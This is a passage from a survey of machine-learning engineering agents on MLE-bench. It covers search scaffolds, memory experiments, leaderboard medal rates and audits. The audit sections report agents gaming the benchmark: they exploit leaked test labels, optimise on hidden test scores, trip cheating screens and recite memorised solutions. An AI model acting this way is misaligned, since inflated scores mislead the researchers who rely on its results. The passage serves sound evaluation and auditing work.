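Many agents that followed AIDE add one main mechanism to the basic search. MLE-STAR searches the web for models before writing its first program, because language models tend to use familiar, outdated ones. It then removes parts of the program one at a time to find which affects the score most, and focuses on refining that part. *ScienceFlow* describes this design and notes that MLE-STAR also checks its programs for data leakage.

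ML-Master combines tree search with memory. When it works on a program, it is also given the results of that program's parent and siblings. Its successor, ML-Master 2.0, carries over lessons from 407 other competitions. MARS (Modular Agent with Reflective Search) also searches a tree. MLEvolve, by Du and colleagues, replaces the tree with a graph, so a new program can borrow from a distant branch. In the invented example, node 7 could have used something learned from the language model in node 3.

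These systems used different models and hardware, so their medal rates don't show what each mechanism contributes. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of memory in a single agent. The baseline drops the oldest attempts when the history no longer fits into 32,000 tokens. A second version, called folding, keeps a short digest of every attempt and lets the agent open any attempt in full. A third merges older attempts into one running summary.

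Each version made 100 attempts at each of ten contests. The score is normalised so that a do-nothing entry gets 0 and the gold threshold gets 100:

| Model | Baseline | Folding | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5 | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| gpt-6-luna | 86.1 | 89.7 | 86.4 |
| gpt-6-sol | 93.2 | 94.7 | 91.6 |

Folding worked best with all three models. A running summary probably loses details an agent needs later, such as why a change failed. Folding closed 19 per cent of the remaining distance to the gold threshold for gpt-oss-120b, 26 per cent for gpt-6-luna and 22 per cent for gpt-6-sol, so by that measure it helped all three about equally. The gain in points fell from 5.6 with the weakest model to 1.5 with the strongest, but the strongest had less room to improve, so the drop may not mean that strong models need less help with memory.

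Tam and colleagues then built an agent called MLEvolver (unrelated to MLEvolve), which combines folding with a rule that deletes lessons the agent has stopped using. With gpt-6-sol, it won medals in 16 of the 22 contests in MLE-bench Lite and beat AIDE running with the same model and number of attempts. MLEvolver received a grade for its submission after every attempt, which MLE-bench normally doesn't allow, so its medal rate isn't comparable with those of agents that had to rely on their own validation scores.

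### Predicting results without running the program

Training a model can take hours, so an agent may test only a few ideas in a day. Ko and colleagues built MLE-World to screen ideas before running them. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on records of 497,056 programs that earlier agents had run. It predicts what a program would print, including any error message and the validation score, from the program itself, a description of the data, the list of installed packages and the time limit.

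On 1,700 unseen programs, MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for a much larger DeepSeek model without this training. MLE-World caught every syntax error, a type of failure that is visible in the code. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

At each step, the agent writes four candidates and uses the predictions to choose one or combine them. To test whether the predictions helped, Ko and colleagues gave the agent the same 150 half-finished searches with and without them. The predictions raised the average percentile from 14.0 to 20.6 when the agent combined candidates (fusion), from 13.0 to 15.4 when it compared them in pairs, and from 10.4 to 15.3 when it revised one candidate repeatedly.

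MLE-World also gives a confidence estimate for each prediction. In a further experiment, the agent skipped the real run when confidence was high, unless the program looked like a new best. This cut the time spent running programs by 30 to 40 per cent, with no clear loss in percentile rank.

The main weakness is that MLE-World was trained on the same 17 contests that Ko and colleagues used for the test, although on different programs. Plain AIDE had no such training, so the comparison partly measures the value of half a million earlier runs. On three contests left out of training, MLE-World's accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent for DeepSeek. The benefit on a new contest will therefore probably be smaller than the main results suggest.

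### Agents trained on competition tasks

Other researchers train the language model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. This works well when an attempt takes seconds, but a Kaggle attempt can take a day, and it is hard to tell from the final score which of several hundred decisions produced it.

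The projects that *MLExpert* surveys get around this in different ways. ML-Agent learns first from demonstrations and then from single steps, so it doesn't have to finish a contest to receive a reward. SandMLE uses tiny synthetic tasks that run quickly. *Learning to Ideate* trains a model only to suggest improvements. Frontis-MA1 trains the operators and then puts them inside an evolutionary search, so training and search can be used together. *MLExpert* itself trains on real contests and divides long attempts into windows, which lets the model learn from results that arrive long after the decisions that led to them.

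A trained agent is harder to evaluate than a new scaffold. If it trained on contests that are also in the test, a higher medal rate may reflect knowledge of those contests. Even without overlap, it may have learned habits that work mainly on Kaggle. MLE-World's drop from 77.9 to 53.3 per cent on unfamiliar contests shows how specific such learning can be, although MLE-World only predicts results and doesn't write programs.

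### Purpose-built search against general coding agents

AIDE was built when a language model received a prompt and returned a program. The model couldn't look at the data or see an error until the scaffold prompted it again. A general coding agent in 2026 can open files, run commands and fix its own code in one long session, which covers much of what Draft, Debug and Improve were for.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* tests whether the extra machinery still helps. The EPFL and Apple team built a deliberately plain agent called Malena, which runs in a single 24-hour coding session with tools for registering a submission, checking the remaining time and hardware, and running jobs in the background. The scaffold prompts the model to continue whenever it stops, but no outside program chooses which solution to work on.

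One experiment compared Malena with four purpose-built systems, MLEvolve, ScienceFlow, AiScientist and Arbor, on 30 contests. In each comparison, every system had the same language model, one GPU and 24 hours. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5 per cent of attempts, and the best of the other four did so in 47.1 per cent. With the other leading models tested, none of the four was significantly better than Malena.

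The results also suggest why. Direct access to files and a command line improved scores more than anything else the team tested. With that access, the model ran a reasonable search by itself. It built one general program, kept its data loading and validation code, and tried changes one after another. Towards the end it began combining models, as Kaggle competitors often do.

Adding more agents didn't help Malena. On 14 harder contests, it won medals in 55.7 per cent of attempts. The rate was 45.2 per cent when it was encouraged to delegate work to assistants, and 52.4 per cent when three copies ran at once. When the three copies could send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3 per cent. Most of that drop came from the choice of which program to submit, because the best program in each run would have won medals 53.0 per cent of the time.

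The case for purpose-built search is stronger with weaker models. With Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in the comparison with other systems, MLEvolve had the higher average, although the confidence intervals for medal rate overlapped. A weak model may need a scaffold to prompt it to debug, try something different or keep going. AIDE's gains with o1-preview fit this explanation.

Some additions also help recent models. Folding improved results even with gpt-6-sol, and removing the list of suspected problems from Chen and colleagues' Pro² Agent lowered its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite by 33 percentage points. But these experiments each removed one part of an elaborate agent, so they don't show that the complete agent would beat a plain coding session, which might keep similar notes without being told to.

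The strongest evidence for search comes from AIRA2, whose eight sub-agents did much better when they built on each other's programs. Malena's results are compatible with this because its three copies competed for one GPU, while each AIRA2 sub-agent had its own. The AIRA2 version without evolution also retained nothing after each submission, unlike Malena. Both experiments are consistent with the view that an agent needs to build on its earlier work, and that one long session is enough for this on a single GPU. With eight GPUs, the sessions need a way to share results.

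The comparison with Malena has two weaknesses. Malena's designers also set up the rival systems and may have understood their own better, although they fixed bugs in the others and tried different settings for them. Malena also spent more on model calls because it kept resending its long history. With GLM 5.2, it cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for AiScientist. Renting the GPU for 24 hours costs $24 to $85, so this difference matters less than it first appears.

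## Medal rates reported from 2024 to 2026

The best medal rate on all 75 MLE-bench contests rose from 17.1 per cent in October 2024 to 61.3 per cent in January 2026, excluding agents known to have used leaked answers. Papers from later in 2026 report rates of up to 80 per cent.

OpenAI ran the 2024 agents itself, but nearly all the later figures come from the teams that built the agents. Each team runs its agent on its own machines and sends OpenAI the grading reports, so outsiders can check the medal count but often can't check how the agent made its predictions.

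### The public leaderboard

Chan and colleagues keep the leaderboard on the benchmark's GitHub page and ask for at least three runs per contest. These entries show how the medal rate changed over 16 months, in per cent:

| Date | Agent | Main model | GPU | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | A10 | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
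| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | H200 | 24 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| Jun 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | A100 | 12 | 48.5 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 29.3 |
| Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | V100 | 12 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| Oct 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A800 | 24 | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2 × RTX 4090 | 24 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
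| Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | H100 | 24 | 80.3 | 58.8 | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | H200 | 12 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray (known leakage) | four models | A100 | 24 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 |

The leaderboard doesn't list GPUs, so that column comes from the teams' papers and submissions.

Chan and colleagues mark Disarray's 77.8 per cent for known leakage, as they do when a team says its agent used leaked test labels. An unmarked entry shows only that the team hasn't disclosed any leakage, which is weaker evidence than an independent check that found none.

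The record medal rate rose fastest in late 2025. The agent InternAgent held the record on 12 September with 36.4 per cent, and PiEvolve raised it to 61.3 per cent on 5 January 2026. Six other entries set new records in between, so the jump doesn't depend on a single team's result.

The top of the leaderboard has changed since then. A version with entries up to 14 February 2026 puts Disarray first. The version that *ScienceFlow* reproduced in August leaves out the two marked agents, Disarray and LoongFlow, and puts Baidu's Famou-Agent 2.0 first with 64.4 per cent, ahead of AIBuildAI (63.1) and MARS+ (62.7). According to besthub.dev's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, the benchmark began to separate the marked entries on 23 March 2026. Slides about *MARS* claim that it was first in February 2026, which seems to leave out Disarray's entry, dated 3 February.

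OpenAI plans to archive this leaderboard and start a new one once it has made the promised repairs. *ScienceFlow* and a later paper from Google still compare their agents with the old leaderboard, so the new one had probably not appeared by then.

### Papers from the middle and end of 2026

Praxist, an agent from the company Sapient Intelligence, has the highest reported medal rate. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) compare it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which they ran on the same contests. Chen and colleagues report two results for their own Pro² Agent and list one for AIBuildAI-2.

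| Agent | Main model | GPU | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All 75 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | H200 | 12 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 46.7 | 65.3 | mean of three runs |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | up to 2 | 24 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 | mean of three runs |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | A100 | 24 | – | – | – | 70.7 | – |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | A100 | 24 | – | – | – | 70.7 | one run |
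| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | A100 | 48 | – | – | – | 76.0 | one run |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | H100s, up to 8 jobs at once | 24 or 36 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 53.3 | 73.3 | one run |
| Praxist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | H100s, up to 8 jobs at once | 24 or 36 | 90.9 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 80.0 | best accepted attempt |

Chen and colleagues call their 76.0 per cent the highest medal rate reported on the full benchmark. Praxist's 80.0 per cent is higher, but for each contest it counts only the "highest-scoring official attempt" that passed Li and colleagues' integrity check. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have chosen among attempts by their scores on the hidden test data. Most agents have to choose by validation score, which lowered the medal rates of those in AIRA-dojo by 9 to 13 percentage points.

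Praxist also made very many attempts. Li and colleagues rejected 90,423 of them, about 1,200 per contest, because they derived from contaminated work. In nine contests they had to replace the best attempt with a clean one, which lowered the medal in four. The checking was evidently strict, but it doesn't remove the advantage of picking the best of many attempts by test score. Li and colleagues decline to compare their results with the public leaderboard, because its entries are averages over several runs under different conditions.

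Praxist won 60 medals and Claude Code won 55. Five of Claude Code's contests had no accepted score after the benchmark's screen for serious cheating, and Li and colleagues count these as failures. If Claude Code had won medals in all five without cheating, the two agents would have tied. Praxist has a clearer lead in gold medals (49 against 34), although choosing by test score would also turn some bronzes and silvers into golds. The difference in cost is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues report that Praxist spent $3,054 on model calls (about $41 per contest) and Claude Code spent $38,370 (about $512 per contest).

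### Why the rows are not like for like

The most obvious differences are in hardware and time. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 had one V100, a chip from 2017, for 12 hours per contest. MARS+ had two H100s for 24 hours, and an agent called Neo took 36 hours. MARS and MARS+ came from the same team at Google, and both used Gemini 3 Pro Preview. MARS won medals in 56.0 per cent of attempts on one A100, and MARS+ in 62.7 per cent on two H100s. The difference of five contests might be due to the hardware, though the team may have changed other things too.

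The model column also doesn't fully show how the agents differ. Disarray combines Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. PiEvolve uses GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for some of its parts, and Pro² Agent has the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro supervise the model that writes the code. Neo's makers don't disclose its model. These agents' scores therefore don't measure the performance of the listed model alone.

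Some teams didn't finish three runs of every contest. For PiEvolve, LoongFlow and two others, the leaderboard counts the missing runs as failures. An agent that completed two runs of a contest and won a medal in both scores 67 per cent on that contest instead of 100. This rule keeps a team from raising its score by leaving out bad runs, but it can make an agent look worse than it is.

*ScienceFlow* also used a repaired version of the faulty speech-recognition contest, and its agent won a medal there. Most of the figures it cites for comparison presumably include the standard version. One contest is worth 1.3 points, so the repair can account for at most that much of ScienceFlow's 4.9-point lead over MLEvolve.

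Results on subsets need even more care. EurekAgent's medal rate of 85.7 per cent would top both tables, but it is based on six medals in seven contests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports a result on MLE-bench-30, a subset, so that result doesn't belong in either table.

How much a subset changes the result depends on the agent. Two-thirds of the contests in MLE-bench-30 are in the medium tier. If its contests are typical of their tiers, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 would win medals in about 29 per cent of attempts on the subset, compared with 35 per cent on all 75 contests. ScienceFlow would win medals in about 70 per cent on both, because it does almost as well in the medium tier as in the low one. A conversion between subset and full scores that worked for the agents of 2025 would therefore be wrong for those of 2026.

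### Best of three against the average

A medal rate can be the average across three runs or the share of competitions in which at least one of the three runs won a medal. The two figures can differ widely for an agent whose results vary between runs.

Suppose an agent always wins a medal in 30 of the 75 contests and never wins one in another 15. In each of the remaining 30, it has a one-in-three chance per run. It then wins 40 medals in an average run, a rate of 53.3 per cent. The chance that all three runs fail in one of the uncertain contests is

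$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{8}{27} \approx 0.30,$$

so at least one run succeeds in about 21 of those 30. Counted by the best of three, the agent wins medals in about 51 contests, or 68.1 per cent. The extra 15 points come only from the way of counting.

ScienceFlow's medal rate is 70.2 per cent when averaged over its three runs and 72.0 per cent when a medal in any run counts. The two figures are close because its two weaker runs did nearly as well as the best one and won no medals that it had missed. Comparing the invented agent's any-run rate of 68.1 per cent with ScienceFlow's average would make the two agents look about equally good, although their averages are 17 points apart.

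### Where the gains fell

Converting the rates into contests shows where the extra medals came from. These are the average numbers of contests with a medal in one run:

| Agent | Low, out of 22 | Medium, out of 38 | High, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview, October 2024 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| R&D-Agent with GPT-5, September 2025 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 6.3 |
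| ScienceFlow, August 2026 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 6.7 |

Low-complexity contests accounted for just over half of the gain between the first two agents. Medium-complexity contests then contributed the most, accounting for 20 of the 26 contests by which ScienceFlow leads R&D-Agent. In 2024 the medium and high tiers were about equally hard for agents, but by August 2026 ScienceFlow won medals in three-quarters of the medium contests and fewer than half of the high ones.

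PiEvolve, MLEvolve, Famou-Agent 2.0, ScienceFlow and Iris then all reached the same medal rate on the low tier, 80.3 per cent. Pro² Agent did better, averaging 89.4 per cent on the same 22 contests over three runs.

Medal rates in the high tier have also risen slowly. ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 42.2 per cent of its contests in December 2025, and the best unmarked agents since then have mostly scored between 40 and 47 per cent. Because the tier has only 15 contests, that range is a difference of about one contest. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 won eight medals and Praxist won nine, which may be a real advance, but each result comes from a single run of the benchmark with much more hardware than usual.

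### Contests that still yield no medals

*ScienceFlow* publishes its results contest by contest, which shows where a strong agent still fails. It won no medal in any of its three runs in these 21:

| Tier | Contests without a medal |
|---|---|
| Low | taxi fares; dog breeds; catheter placement in X-rays; one monthly practice contest |
| Medium | ordering the cells of code notebooks; magnetic interactions in molecules; tagging online questions; neutrino directions; biased toxicity ratings; answering questions from Wikipedia; salt deposits in seismic images; digestive-tract scans; ventilator pressure |
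| High | reading drawings of molecules; aircraft contrails; harmful brain activity; neck fractures; breast cancer; COVID-19 X-rays; smartphone location; Vesuvius scrolls |

The known faults in the catheter, molecular-interaction and practice contests may partly explain three of these failures. The fault in the smartphone contest makes it easier, because the supplied files leak enough information for a perfect score. ScienceFlow's failure there suggests that it didn't use the leaked information.

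Other agents do much better on some of the same contests. For neutrinos, lower scores are better, and for the other four, higher ones are:

| Contest | ScienceFlow | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | Praxist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging questions | 0.504 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Ordering notebook cells | 0.791 | 0.861 | 0.823 |
| Digestive-tract scans | 0.690 | 0.627 | 0.872 |
| Neutrino directions | 1.359 | 1.005 | 1.056 |
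| Breast cancer | 0.123 | 0.472 | 0.275 |

No agent is best at all of these, so which contests go unsolved depends a good deal on the agent. At least some of ScienceFlow's 21 failures reflect its own weaknesses more than a limit that all agents share.

One contest in which an agent has since won a medal involves converting 2.42 million images of chemical structures into text. Each structure must be written as a line in a strict notation, where one wrong atom count can spoil everything after it. Chen and colleagues found no medal for this contest in the runs of AIRA, MARS and MARS+ they examined. ScienceFlow's predictions averaged 4.85 character edits from the correct answers. Pro² Agent first cropped the empty margins and enlarged the images, which cut its validation error from above 15 edits to 4.61. It then made the program reject chemically impossible text, which lowered the error to 1.73.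 It scored 1.89 on the hidden test data and won bronze.

Chen and colleagues report that the same agent, Pro² Agent, failed on a breast cancer task. Fewer than 2 per cent of the cases are cancer, the mammograms measure about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, and the specks of calcium that can indicate cancer may cover less than 0.1 per cent of an image. The agent worked out that shrinking the images lost the detail needed to detect these specks. It trained a small network on larger images, which raised its validation score from 0.258 to 0.351. Training then became unstable with a bigger network, and the score fell to 0.044. The agent's attempt to stabilise the training exceeded its four-hour limit for a single experiment.

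Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to limited computing resources. This is plausible and would help explain why so many contests with large medical images remain unsolved. But Claude Code scored higher on this contest, so the agent's score was not the best possible, even if Claude Code had more GPUs.

### Gains from models and gains from scaffolds

A few pairs of published results change mainly the model or mainly the scaffold:

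| What changed | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, in AIDE | GPT-4o, 8.6% | o1-preview, 17.1% | 8.5 |
| Model, in R&D-Agent | o1-preview, 22.4% | GPT-5, 35.1% | 12.7 |
| Model, in Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.6% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 64.4% | 4.9 |
| Model, in MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 61.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 65.3% | 4.0 |
| Scaffold, with o1-preview | AIDE, 17.1% | R&D-Agent, 22.4% | 5.3 |
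| Scaffold, with DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master, 29.3% | InternAgent, 36.4% | 7.1 |
| Scaffold, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent, 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0, 59.6% | 16.0 |

Only the first pair comes from a controlled experiment. R&D-Agent had half as much time with GPT-5 as with o1-preview, so the better model may add more than 12.7 points. But R&D-Agent's developers may also have improved the scaffold in the four months between the two entries. The leaderboard lists no public source code for Famou-Agent, so outsiders can't easily tell what produced the 16-point gain.

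The pairs still suggest that neither models nor scaffolds alone explain the whole rise. Scaffolds probably mattered most during the rapid climb of late 2025. In the three weeks from 16 December, ML-Master 2.0, Famou-Agent 2.0 and PiEvolve reached 56.4, 59.6 and 61.3 per cent with three different main models. Famou-Agent 2.0 used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had won medals in 43.6 per cent of attempts in October. If one new model had driven the climb, an agent using an older model would probably have scored well below the others.

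The spread among agents with the same model supports the same conclusion. The 24-hour leaderboard entries that use Gemini 3 Pro Preview as their main model have medal rates from 50.7 per cent for Leeroo to 64.4 per cent for Famou-Agent 2.0, a difference of about ten contests. Hardware differences and Leeroo's missing runs will explain some of this gap.

Two controlled experiments on MLE-bench Lite give cleaner evidence. *ScienceFlow* reports a medal rate of 80.3 per cent for the full agent. The rate was 66.7 per cent when the agent could not return to an earlier saved version of its work, and 69.7 per cent without the part that allocates hardware to jobs. Removing either part therefore meant medals in two or three fewer of the 22 contests.

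Chen and colleagues measured how often an agent wins a medal with its first complete program, written before it has any scores to learn from. A plain coding loop did so in 12.1 per cent of attempts. With the same models, an agent that first searched the web for methods won medals in 28.8 per cent, and Pro² Agent, which also works out what makes the contest difficult, in 57.6 per cent. The web searches might turn up winners' accounts of these contests, so the gain may not carry over fully to a new problem.

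In results from mid-2026, Claude Code, a general coding tool, won medals in 73.3 per cent of contests with Opus 4.8, more than any purpose-built agent had on the public leaderboard without a leakage mark. This suggests that a strong enough model needs little specialised scaffolding. ScienceFlow came within about three percentage points of that result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, a much cheaper model, and at most two GPUs, which suggests that good scaffolding can make up for a weaker model. Nobody has published a test of both models in both scaffolds on the same hardware across all 75 contests, which would separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

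## Audits for leaked labels, memorised solutions and rule-breaking

A medal rate measures how often an agent's predictions were good enough to earn a medal, regardless of how the agent produced them. If the answers were in the task's files, or the winner's code was in the model's training data, the rate overstates what the agent could do on a new problem. Researchers have checked for both problems and for agents that break the rules, but the most thorough checks on MLE-bench date from 2024 and cover much weaker models than today's.

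### Four contests that leak their answers

Label leakage is a fault in a task that lets an agent read or infer the correct test answers from the files it receives. OpenAI lists four MLE-bench contests with this fault:

- In gesture recognition, the data files for the test recordings still contain the names of the gestures.
- In smartphone positioning, log files supplied with the test data make a perfect score trivial.
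- In kidney segmentation, files that accompany the test images make a near-perfect score trivial. OpenAI says they should go.
- In the pizza contest, competitors predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit succeeded. One field gives the username of the person who sent the pizza, and only a successful request has one. OpenAI says the benchmark should drop this contest.

An agent can benefit from a leak without trying to cheat. In the pizza contest, the leak is an ordinary table column that predicts the outcome perfectly, so a program that trains on every column will use it. A careful data scientist would suspect the column and remove it, but an agent that only looks at its validation score has no reason to, because the leak raises that score too.

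Exploiting the gesture leak takes more deliberate work, because the agent has to open the test files and sort the names. One team reported the leak to OpenAI after the team's agent found and exploited it.

### How much the leaks can be worth

If $L$ of a benchmark's $N$ contests have leaks, the leaks can raise an agent's medal rate by at most $100L/N$ percentage points. This maximum is reached when the agent wins medals in all $L$ contests only because of the leaks.

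| Set of contests | Contests that leak | Largest possible gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | all four | 5.3 |
| Low complexity (MLE-bench Lite), 22 | pizza | 4.5 |
| Medium complexity, 38 | gestures, kidneys | 5.3 |
| High complexity, 15 | smartphones | 6.7 |
| MLE-bench-30 | gestures, kidneys, smartphones | 10.0 |

Disarray's medal rate of 77.8 per cent amounts to about 58.3 medals per run. Counting all four leaking contests as failures leaves 54.3 medals, a rate of 72.4 per cent. This is harsh, because an agent that did not exploit the leaks might still have won some of those medals. Excluding the four contests gives a rate of at least 76.5 per cent on the other 71. Either way, Disarray stays well ahead of Famou-Agent 2.0, at 64.4 per cent, because the leaks can explain at most four of the roughly ten medals per run that separate the two agents.

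This calculation assumes that the agent had an unfair advantage only in the four contests on OpenAI's list. The list includes only leaks that people have found and reported, so there may be others. The bound also fails if an agent can get the answers other than through the supplied files. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, reports that its auditors could recover the hidden labels for 74 of the 75 contests. This shows a weakness in the benchmark but is not evidence that any agent on the leaderboard exploited it.

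### What the leakage mark covers

A more ordinary way to gain an advantage in all 75 contests is to let the agent see its test scores. MLE-bench's grading program runs on the developers' own machines, so a scaffold can grade every candidate program on the hidden answers and use the results to guide the search. Because MLE-bench has a single test set, an agent that overfits to it keeps any medal it gains that way, whereas a Kaggle competitor who overfits to the public leaderboard is still judged on the private one.

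In February 2026, hundredwz submitted results for the LoongFlow team, and another user objected that the agent was optimising directly on private test scores. A maintainer replied that teams did not have to provide source code or fully describe their methods, and the entry went onto the leaderboard. OpenAI later separated this entry and Disarray's from the others.

OpenAI applies the leakage mark to entries submitted after 24 April 2025, relying on what teams disclose about their own agents. One developer argued in a complaint on the benchmark's GitHub page that this penalises honesty. By the developer's count, 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard came with a complete public implementation, and five had neither code nor a technical report. The developer wrote that Disarray's team had itself reported using test-set feedback, but had not published code that would show how it worked.

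The same developer found two unmarked agents whose public code used test grades. Leeroo's agent stopped a run as soon as the grader awarded any medal. Its paper discloses this rule, which keeps the agent from replacing a medal-winning program with a worse one, as AIDE sometimes did. The repository for Famou-Agent, the top agent on the unmarked list, contained an example that rewarded candidate programs for their test scores. Its team said that the agent learned only from a separate validation set. The example doesn't establish that the leaderboard runs used test scores, but nobody outside the team can rule that out.

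The agents that Toledo and colleagues tested on MLE-bench Lite would have gained 9 to 13 points just by choosing their final program by test score. If Disarray gained 9 points this way and 5.3 from the leaking contests, that would account for its whole 13.3-point lead over Famou-Agent 2.0. Its gain from test scores could also be much smaller than 9 points, or much larger if they guided the entire search. The 72.4 per cent figure corrects for four faulty tasks but not for any use of test scores, so it shouldn't be treated as a clean estimate of Disarray's ability.

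### Tests for memorised solutions in 2024

Contamination occurs when a model scores higher because it saw the task, its data or its solutions in training. It can't be detected by inspecting the task's files. Chan and colleagues had some reason to expect it. In early experiments, they gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of the dataset from Kaggle's well-known Titanic contest, and it could continue the dataset for several more. They also tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gave up because the service kept blocking the model's output as recitation.

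For GPT-4o, Chan and colleagues first measured how familiar the base model was with each contest. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and earlier research suggests that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens of documents it trained on. They defined familiarity with a document of $T$ tokens as the average probability

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

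A document's familiarity is the average probability assigned to its tokens, so a four-token document with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 would have a familiarity of 0.6. For each contest, the study averaged familiarity over the main competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are usually the winners' accounts of their methods. It found no correlation between this average and GPT-4o's normalised score.

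The measure is rough because a model can give high probabilities to a page full of stock phrases even if it never saw the page. Famous contests may also attract stronger teams, which raises the gold threshold and could hide any benefit from knowing the solutions. With 75 contests, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect.

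In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to remove the contest's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text that an agent didn't strictly need. If GPT-4o was recognising contests and reciting solutions, this should have lowered its medal rate. Over ten runs, the rate was 8.4 ± 1.0 per cent with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5 ± 0.6 per cent with the originals.

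Those errors combine to about 1.2 points, so the true effect of the rewriting could plausibly range from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 2.4. A loss of 2.4 points would be more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The experiment rules out that most of GPT-4o's success came from recognising the description, but a smaller effect is still possible. The rewriting also didn't change the data, so a model that knows a contest well might recognise it from the column names.

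### Why the result for GPT-4o doesn't cover later models

Chan and colleagues say that their findings may not hold for future models. Later models have trained on more recent text, which may include MLE-bench's code and public discussion of how agents did on it. Some developers now train models directly on archived Kaggle contests.

GPT-4o was also a poor test case because, when run in AIDE, it failed to produce a valid file in 45 per cent of runs. A model that can't get its code to run gains little from having memorised the winning solution. A stronger model that had memorised the same material could use it to win more medals.

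Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that the problem has grown. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that gains on that software engineering test increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models could reproduce complete benchmark questions with reference answers that were not in the prompt. It also describes a music task with a hidden test of four vocal ranges. The instructions didn't mention the ranges, but the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four. None of this evidence comes from Kaggle contests, but it makes it unsafe to assume that the models behind the 2026 medal rates are as uncontaminated as GPT-4o seemed to be.

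*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, from EPFL and Apple, checked recent models on MLE-bench by comparing its agents' code on 30 contests with 1,350 human solutions. The agents' code overlapped with the human solutions less than those solutions overlapped with each other. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying. But Kaggle competitors often copy from one another (the OpenVaccine notebook was copied 936 times), so an agent could borrow a good deal and still overlap less than they do.

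### Old contests against recent ones

A more direct approach is to test agents on contests that ended too recently for the model to have trained on. *AutoMind* (2025) points out that most MLE-bench contests date from before 2023 and that models have probably seen them in training. It also tests agents on two recent competitions, but two are too few to estimate how much this exposure affects scores.

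Kompete-bench allows a larger comparison, with 11 recent contests and 15 old ones. In 2025, Kulibaba and colleagues ran their own agent, KompeteAI, and several others on both parts, three times each. No agent won a medal in the recent contests. At least a tenth of the teams in any Kaggle contest win medals, so one entry picked at random from each of the 11 leaderboards would win at least one medal in total, on average.

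Because medals could not separate the agents, Kulibaba and colleagues used the share of human competitors that each agent beat. KompeteAI did best on the recent contests, and its results fell when they removed parts of it:

| Version of KompeteAI | Humans beaten, old contests (%) | Humans beaten, recent contests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 47.6 | 14.0 |
| Without retrieval of outside ideas | 45.1 | 11.6 |
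| Without merging of solutions | 38.5 | 9.5 |
| Without predicted scores | 41.6 | 7.4 |

The drop from 47.6 to 14 per cent is consistent with contamination, but several other factors could each account for much of it. The old contests date from 2014 to 2017 and are mostly straightforward. The recent ones had large prizes, and Kulibaba and colleagues say that winning a medal in them takes creative ideas or a great many trained models. Agents had only six hours per contest, which probably hurt them more on hard problems. They also lost the advantage of newer tools in the recent contests.

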